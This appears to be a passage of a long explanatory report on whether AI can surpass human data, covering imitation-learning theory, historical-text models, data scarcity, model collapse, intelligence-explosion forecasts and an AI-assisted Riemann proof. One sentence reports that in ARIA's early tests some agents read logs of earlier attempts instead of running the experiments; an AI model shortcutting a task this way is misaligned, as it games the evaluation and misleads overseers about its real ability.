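In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that an imitator makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the steps while it is in situations the expert would have visited. In the worst case, a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining T − t steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected loss of about

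ε × T² ÷ 2

so the loss grows with the square of the length of the task. If the imitator makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, it loses about half a step on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 48 in a task of 1,000.

The next year, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The imitator drives, and the expert says what she would have done at each point, including at the edge of the road. The algorithm adds her answers to the training data, retrains the imitator on the enlarged set, and repeats the process. If recovering from any mistake then takes at most u steps, the total loss is roughly u × ε × T. When u is 5, that is a twentieth of a step in the short task and half a step in the long one. DAgger does not help when recovery is impossible, for example if the first mistake takes the car over a cliff.

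DAgger needs a learner that acts, but it does not need rewards, and a person provides all its corrections. It belongs to reading B of "human data alone", and under perfect conditions the learner matches the expert but does not surpass them. Sometimes the learner does not even need to act. When Dean Pomerleau taught a van to steer by imitation around 1990, he shifted the recorded camera images sideways and adjusted the steering to match, which produced examples of recovery that no driver had provided.

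Later theory has softened the result. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, describe a finding by Dylan Foster and colleagues from 2024 that the apparent gap between plain imitation and learning under correction disappears when the learner can represent the expert's behaviour accurately. The older bound holds ε fixed while the task gets longer. But a demonstration of 1,000 steps also contains ten times as many examples as one of 100. If a learner has n demonstrations and its error rate falls in proportion to the total number of steps it has seen, ε is about c ÷ (n × T) for some constant c, and

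ε × T² = c × T ÷ n

which grows only in proportion to T.

This works if one rule covers every step, as when the same network predicts every token of a text. If the right behaviour changes at each step, a longer demonstration gives no extra examples of what to do at any particular step. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) collects results in which the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the task's length. One of the methods it lists also lets the learner practise without rewards or corrections, to find out how the environment responds. This lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, so a task 100 times as long would need 1,000 times as many demonstrations instead of 10,000 times as many.

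The requirement that the learner can represent the expert is also demanding. Viano and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones in simulated control tasks. In the most successful method, the learner asked the expert about situations it had reached by itself and estimated how good each action was instead of copying the expert's choices exactly. This method's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. A cook with two identical pans may pick up either one, and an imitator wastes effort predicting which. It is easier to learn only that both pans are equally good, but Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with only recordings cannot learn this way without further assumptions.

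Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a similar argument about language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 5,000-token answer has a less than 1% chance of being right. But many mistakes are recoverable. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, notice a mistake and still reach the right answer. Their pretraining text included examples of recovery, whereas recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. An imitator's own mistakes are therefore a serious reason for practice in driving and robotics, but a weaker one in fields where people record their mistakes as well as their successes.

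### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

The remaining reason to act on the world is that some facts aren't recorded anywhere. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who imagines a very capable AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people then knew. When asked how to land on the moon, it answers that the moon is a god floating in the sky. Silver and Sutton make the same point with their example of an agent that learned from human thought of 5,000 years ago. They add that an agent with no access to real-world data, however sophisticated, becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

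Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he says a system that passed would be AGI.

The test depends less on experiments than it may first appear, because Einstein did not need a new one between 1911 and 1915. He knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, but astronomers had known this for decades. The measurement that made the theory famous, of starlight bending near the Sun, came in 1919. If Einstein could get from the records of 1911 to general relativity by thinking, those records were enough for at least one person, and Silver and Sutton's claim that each advance required interaction with the world is too strong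 in this case. Einstein did rely on earlier experiments, but their results were already in the literature.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different conclusion from the same history in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction derives consequences from premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but Zahavy thinks they cannot invent a kind of explanation that nobody has put into words. Very little data conflicted with Newton's theory, so induction would not have led to a new theory of gravity. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises the argument, a system that only reduced its errors would have explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, as astronomers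 did when they proposed Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning.

Zahavy argues that Einstein got further by imagining what a person would feel in free fall or in an accelerating lift, and that an AI would need a simulation of the physical world to do the same. This is an argument for a different kind of model, but not necessarily for experiments. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is an awkward test of it, because Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read both papers. Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if it started from Einstein's assumptions, and this equivalence is one of the most important of them. The model would still have to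 think of gravity as curved spacetime, which Einstein began to do in 1912, but a 1906 cutoff would be a stricter test of the leap that Zahavy considers impossible.

### Language models trained on old texts

Several teams have trained models from scratch on old books and newspapers for this test, because telling a current model to forget the last century isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question.

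Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to Hassabis's proposal. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, drawing on a feature in *Nature*). Hla described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that sounded like old physics books.

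*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest of these models with published details. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers gave it and smaller models of the same kind a few example programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models solved slightly more. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. So it understood something about inverses, but this is far from inventing computer science.

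These models are weak at much easier things. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
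| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, so the scores understate the ability of models trained on old text. Even so, a model that barely beats guessing at school science could not be expected to discover general relativity, and its failure is almost no evidence that a stronger model would fail too. The models are weak partly because the text they learn from is poor. Software transcribes old books from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learns from text with the usual transcription errors only about 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. The amount of text is also a limit, since Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens to train their model, TypewriterLM.

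A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training text through things like modern editors' footnotes and wrong dates in library catalogues. An early version of talkie was trained on text that was supposed to end in 1930, but when asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The final version still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If such a model wrote down Einstein's equations, sceptics would want to check whether they were already in its 260 billion tokens of training text.

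Developers check for leaks by measuring how surprised a model is by descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues found that historical models become more surprised by events after their cutoffs, whereas a modern model's surprise stays fairly level. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model trained on text up to 1840, found that surprise at events after 1840 rose by about as much in a model whose training data contained the test text itself. A rise in surprise is therefore weak evidence of a clean cutoff, since models trained on older writing may be more surprised by later periods for other reasons.

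Simulated worlds avoid the problem of leaks. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but not the law. The researchers found that it had in effect a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Janus suggested that a model can learn the rules behind its examples as a physicist infers laws from orbits. This model had nearly ideal data for doing so but learned a collection of shortcuts instead. However, it was small and trained only on orbits, whereas Newton could draw on a good deal of mathematics and astronomy.

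### What computation can settle and what needs an experiment

The 1911 test combines two tasks, thinking of a theory and finding out whether it is true. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a column by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, argues that these are different. A valid proof settles the Riemann hypothesis whatever the universe is like, but a theory of gravity can be mathematically flawless and still not describe our universe. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent and fitted Einstein's special relativity. Mathematics alone could not have ruled it out, but it wrongly predicted that starlight does not bend near the Sun.

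Many questions in physics are still closer to mathematics than to measurement, because the laws are known and the hard part is working out their consequences. AI is already very good at these. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where its answers differed from the official solutions, the experts had made the mistake. Researchers at Yale reviewed 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 actual physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, reference answers or grading.

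Other questions cannot be answered by computation alone. The existing literature does not imply which of two candidate theories of quantum gravity is right, or whether a new drug damages the liver in one patient in 10,000. Neither a model with only text nor a human expert with only a library could answer these questions. This limit does not rule out a system that surpasses every scientist at interpreting the existing evidence, proposing theories and choosing which experiment to do next.

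A learner can also get new evidence without changing anything. The astronomers of 1919 did so by working out where to stand and when to look. Choosing where to look makes each result more informative. Suppose an alloy fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it survived at one temperature. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the limit to within a degree in ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Someone relying on records of tests at random temperatures can reach the same precision, but needs about 2,000 tests, 200 times as many.

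AI systems have begun to make such choices themselves. At Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses that researchers fire at a rubidium atom, and it collects the results. It can do a week of human work in one night. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, has tested whether models can uncover the hidden rules of invented worlds by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

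## What can replace human data above the human level?

A company whose model writes weak contracts can pay good lawyers to write better ones to train it on. Once the model writes better contracts than any lawyer, better examples have to come from its own work or from experiments, and both cost far more than copying text from the web.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the public stock of human text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, they expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Developers would use it up sooner by overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than is efficient because small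 models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI published the estimate as an update to one from 2022, in which high-quality text ran out by about 2026. The date moved later partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than people had assumed.

Filtering has mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the best public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing by a factor of 12.0, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Large models may gain less from filtering because they have room to absorb poor text as well as good. Patel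 and Han also think the main value of new designs was to make bigger training runs possible, which their small runs could not show. But if data did drive most of the progress, the supply matters, because there is only one internet and a limit to how well anyone can filter it.

### Checking answers and training on them

The main substitute for human examples is the model's own output, once it has been checked. The model uses a lot of computation on a problem, for instance by making hundreds of attempts or reasoning for hours, and then trains on the results that pass the check. This training lets it do as well with less computation, and it repeats the process on harder problems. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, using tree search to find better moves and the rules of Go to determine the winner.

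Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, so it needs 100 attempts on average for each correct solution. If training on those solutions raises its success rate to 50%, it needs only two, and the developer can use the saved attempts on harder problems that the model now solves 1% of the time. Even if each round of training only makes the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, the next round starts with a more capable model.

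The cycle depends on the checker. Say it accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability *p*, the share of accepted answers that are actually right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With *f* at 1% and a model that is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 1% of the time, only about half of them are, and at 0.1% the share falls to 9%. The harder the problem, the more accurate the checker has to be. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so the cycle works on very hard theorems. Only an extraordinarily good judge of business plans would accept as few as 1% of the bad ones.

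This is why developers have had most success with self-generated data in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Generating data is expensive even there. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen sharply to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing. Some guess that the companies also use about 20% of their computing to generate data.

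### Model collapse

In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that text from language models can get steadily worse when each model is trained on the unchecked output of the one before. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

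When each model learns from the previous model's writing, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and each model writes 1,000 words for its successor. Even a model that matches the frequencies perfectly has a 37% chance of never using the word. If that happens, its successor never sees the word, and no later model can bring it back. A common word is much less likely to disappear, so the writing becomes blander before it becomes nonsense.

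The experiment attracted a lot of attention as a forecast of what would happen once AI-written text filled the web. But developers don't usually throw away their old data. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping even a tenth of the original text made the decline much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further and added each generation's output to everything that came before. In the simple case of fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they proved that the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error if each dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, it is

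1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations follow.

Keeping the old data stops the decline, but it doesn't make the model better than its source. That requires selecting the better outputs. Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained networks on output from other networks in two tasks, a matrix calculation and summarising news. Performance suffered when they used all of this output, but recovered when they kept only the better answers. An imperfect checker could be enough to select them, as long as it was good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

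Unchecked text can also help if it contains connections that ordinary training misses. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its own training collection, then added them to the collection. The additions gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. Since the new documents contained no new facts about the world, the result suggests, like the measure of epiplexity, that a limited learner can learn more from a fixed record by using computation to process it.

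### How much less data people need

People learn from far less data than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. The largest language models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

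Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone cannot close the gap. He relies on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the text that nobody could predict. The estimated exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. If a developer splits a fixed amount of computing optimally between size and data, the size term A/N^α is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

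This is a little unfair to current models, because companies overtrain them. Patel and Han say that frontier models get up to 100 times the optimal amount of data for their size. At 100 times, the formula implies that making the model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 140, which still leaves a gap of at least several hundredfold. A better objection is that the formula only describes transformers, the networks behind language models, trained in the way that was cheapest when text was plentiful, so it can't be used to predict how a different method would perform.

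Patel answers several other objections to the comparison:

- Evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining. But the genome takes up 3 gigabytes by Patel's count, which is generous, while the largest models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good learning rules and goals than to have stored knowledge.
- People also see, hear and touch things. Patel puts this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Measurements by Kristin Koch and colleagues in 2006 suggest that the eyes alone send the brain about 10 million bits a second, which over a childhood would exceed the largest text collections. But people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so the extra data can't be what makes the difference.
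- A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 16 years of experience with moving objects. Patel replies that models need a great deal of data for each new skill even after pretraining, including work by hundreds of experts in each field.

The last reply is not quite convincing, because a current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. People also depend on earlier experience more than they notice. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game, the time players took to finish it rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. Much of the gap may come from what people already know, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

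Computation can make up for some of the missing human data. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict how the game Minecraft responds to a player's actions. It then practised in a simulation made from those predictions. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task of thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training, and it did better than an earlier agent that had learned from about 100 times as much recorded play. It is unknown whether anyone can do this for science or business, where the rules are much harder to predict than Minecraft's.

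Models' need for so much data may hardly matter for ordinary office work. Nobody would train a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become competent, but a company can train a model this way once and then run millions of copies. This works only where there is plenty of training data, and there is too little above the human level.

### Why Forethought expects a slowdown but no halt

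Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of what happens when the human examples run out. Forethought, a research group, is concerned with a "software intelligence explosion", an intelligence explosion that comes from automated AI research and needs no extra chips. It distinguishes three shortages:

- **Quantity:** more data of a kind that developers already have, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
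- **Quality:** data that shows the same skills at a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solutions.
- **Coverage:** data about skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem during an intelligence explosion. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. But Patel and Han found that much of what looks like software progress may have been better data. Forethought accepts this, so its argument depends mainly on data quality.

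Forethought calls the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their products the "human-quality ceiling". Developers are already close to it in some fields. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and other companies create exercises in which a model has to rebuild complicated existing software. To get data above the ceiling, AI systems have to think for a long time to produce demonstrations better than any they have seen, or invent exercises that lead to better software than anyone has written. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it, but it will take more work than buying data from people.

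Progress can still accelerate above the human level if making the data slows every step by the same proportion. Suppose that without any data problem, successive steps of equal size would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, with each step taking half as long as the last. If making the data adds 50% to every step, they take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5. The whole series takes 36 months instead of 24, but each step still takes half as long as the last. If making the data instead multiplied the step times by 1, then 2, then 4, every step would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportional slowdown, mainly that AI systems have to make their own data both before and after any later step, but there is no evidence yet from above the human level.

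The other problem it raises is poor coverage of new techniques in the training data, which it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, none of that material will exist. A learner as efficient as a person would need only the system's own write-up in its training data, but current models need to see an idea many times in different settings. AI researchers might therefore use old techniques as well as people do but be worse than people at using the techniques AI invents. They could write the missing tutorials themselves, though AI-written text often teaches models less well than human text does. Companies might also avoid promising new techniques because teaching them to models is so expensive. The problem fades once AI systems learn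 as efficiently as people, and Forethought would be surprised if all these delays together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

It regards limited computing power as a greater threat to a software-only explosion, because some improvements only show their value in very large training runs, and those runs would not grow during such an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judges this effect small too, but bases that judgment only on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

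Afterwards, AI systems would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience per job. It points out that a learning method, like AlphaZero's, can carry over to a new field even when a trained network doesn't. Companies may refuse to share their data because it often keeps them ahead of competitors, but Forethought expects that high prices or exclusive arrangements would persuade most of them to share it.

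### The case for stronger bottlenecks

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that AI research can be learned so quickly. In an interview with Transformer, he points out that this research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, wore a camera and explained their work, Reed thinks collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the recordings would take even longer. He expects these delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

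Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI companies, including some that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. He says that the number of top experts in such attacks available to hire is limited, and that companies that try to go faster "just produce slop". He sells expert-made environments, so he benefits if experts are hard to replace, but he also knows better than most people what goes wrong without them.

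These views partly overlap with Forethought's. Forethought agrees that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and its argument for acceleration applies only once AI systems are as good at that research as people. Reed's strongest point is about the stage before that. Reed and Forethought disagree about what comes next, because Reed thinks automated researchers would be particularly bad at inventing new paradigms, while Forethought's argument depends on them inventing a more efficient way to learn.

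In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that such an explosion will happen within three years if computing power is fixed and the supply of real data is roughly fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, puts the chance above 50% and expects the inefficiency with data to "melt away" once AI systems do the research.

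### Patel's change of view

Patel, once one of the best-known sceptics, would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel still thought that models learn inefficiently, but he changed his mind because of their progress in mathematics. They solved famous problems with great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, though there was little sign that they could invent new theories. Theories matter more than most individual results in mathematics, but Patel argues that the reverse is true in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by experiment.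 So AI systems that still learn inefficiently might discover how to learn efficiently.

Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define the measure of success, and that making measures which models can't cheat is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers her by suggesting several measures: how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that data has improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in anything else. Text prediction is easy to measure but, as Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models showed, ability can rise a long way without better prediction. Video games are a better answer to Wu, because a model can't do well on a long series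 of new games by memorising them.

### Starting without human data

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to avoid the problem by never depending on human data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, and systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent would learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, in a world that people build to teach it. Huang and Lin hope the agent will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Both are investors at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that the plan will work.

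So far, only the company's funding, computing power and staff have become public. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was set up in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January. In April it raised $1.1 billion, which Kahn describes as the largest first funding round ever in Europe. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) reports that the company arranged in June to use Google's newest cloud hardware. Three of the six senior people who joined by September had worked on AlphaStar, which learned from human games before it played itself.

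The best evidence for the plan is still AlphaGo Zero, but Go has a perfect simulator, and nobody has one for chemistry or running a company. If people build an approximate one, the agent may become very good at exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Language is a different problem, because an agent that starts from nothing might invent its own language, but it can't learn English except from people who speak it.

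Sutton, who once taught Silver, has doubts about simulators. He founded Oak Lab with another former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be partly wrong and the agent must keep correcting it. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

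Oak Lab has not shown such a system either, but Sutton's university research gives some support to one part of the plan. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values, and networks trained this way kept learning. Sutton also believes the ideas behind this method can stop networks from forgetting what they learned earlier, a separate problem that the picture tasks did not test.

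## Where have AI systems already outperformed every human?

Neither Ineffable Intelligence nor Oak Lab has published results from an agent that learned without human data. The AI systems that set records in 2026 were first trained to predict human text, and some have helped do things that nobody had managed in more than a century. It is hard to say how far above people they are, because most measures of ability stop working near the human maximum.

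### Measuring work that nobody can match

People write exams and their answer keys, so a system that knows more than the examiners loses marks wherever the key is wrong. If 4% of the key is wrong, a perfect system scores 96%, while a candidate who shares the examiners' misconceptions can score 100%. The Yale review of AI physics answers suggests that this may already be happening on some tests. Essays have no answer key, but to grade such a system accurately, markers would have to recognise reasoning better than their own.

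The rules of Go determine the winner, so nobody has to judge how well an AI played. AlphaGo Master won 60 games in a row against top professionals. If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of that would have been 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. But games only measure a program's strength against the opponents it faced, and people have beaten superhuman Go programs with a trick that a much weaker program discovered.

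Outside games, the best evidence comes from open problems, which everyone who tried has failed to solve. Solving a famous conjecture that thousands of people may have attempted is stronger evidence than solving an obscure one that two or three people looked at. A solution also shows that a system can solve a problem, but not how often it solves such problems. OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems its models failed to solve.

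### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Let π(N) be the number of primes up to N and li(N) a standard estimate of it. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every N from 2,657 upwards

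|π(N) − li(N)| < √N × ln N ÷ 8π

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 78,628. The difference of 130 is well within the limit of 550. A computer can count the primes up to a million directly, but only a proof can guarantee that the difference stays within the limit for every larger number.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. They also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls this extension "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

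The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel applies basic logical axioms to look for gaps in the argument. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A checker can still approve a valid proof of the wrong statement, so other tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. The checks took about a day and let people be certain of a result that none of them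 could have verified by reading.

Alpöge had been obsessed with the Riemann hypothesis since childhood, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that his deep understanding of it let him steer the model in the right direction. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compares Alpöge and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

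Alpöge's own note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's trick is to build a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points he wants to count. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if it has *m* repeated zeros at each of *n* points, then

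n × m ≤ d

and there can be at most d ÷ m points. Repeated zeros show up when someone differentiates the function, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the trick has no obvious counterpart for primes. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. They then tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him, and he does not yet understand all of the proof. He has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so nobody outside Anthropic can check his account.

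In August, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but proved something new about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Anthropic reports that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes but stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. On October 6, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Around the same time, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed that a proof of the full hypothesis might come in 2050.

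The result refutes the unhedged version of Silver and Sutton's claim, that agents trained by current methods can't go beyond existing human knowledge, because no human record contained this proof. It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new concept. In the quasi-Riemann proof, Keating found many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. He thinks the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much is existing technique. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Such a connection would be closer to what Swanson did with fish oil, on a vastly larger scale.

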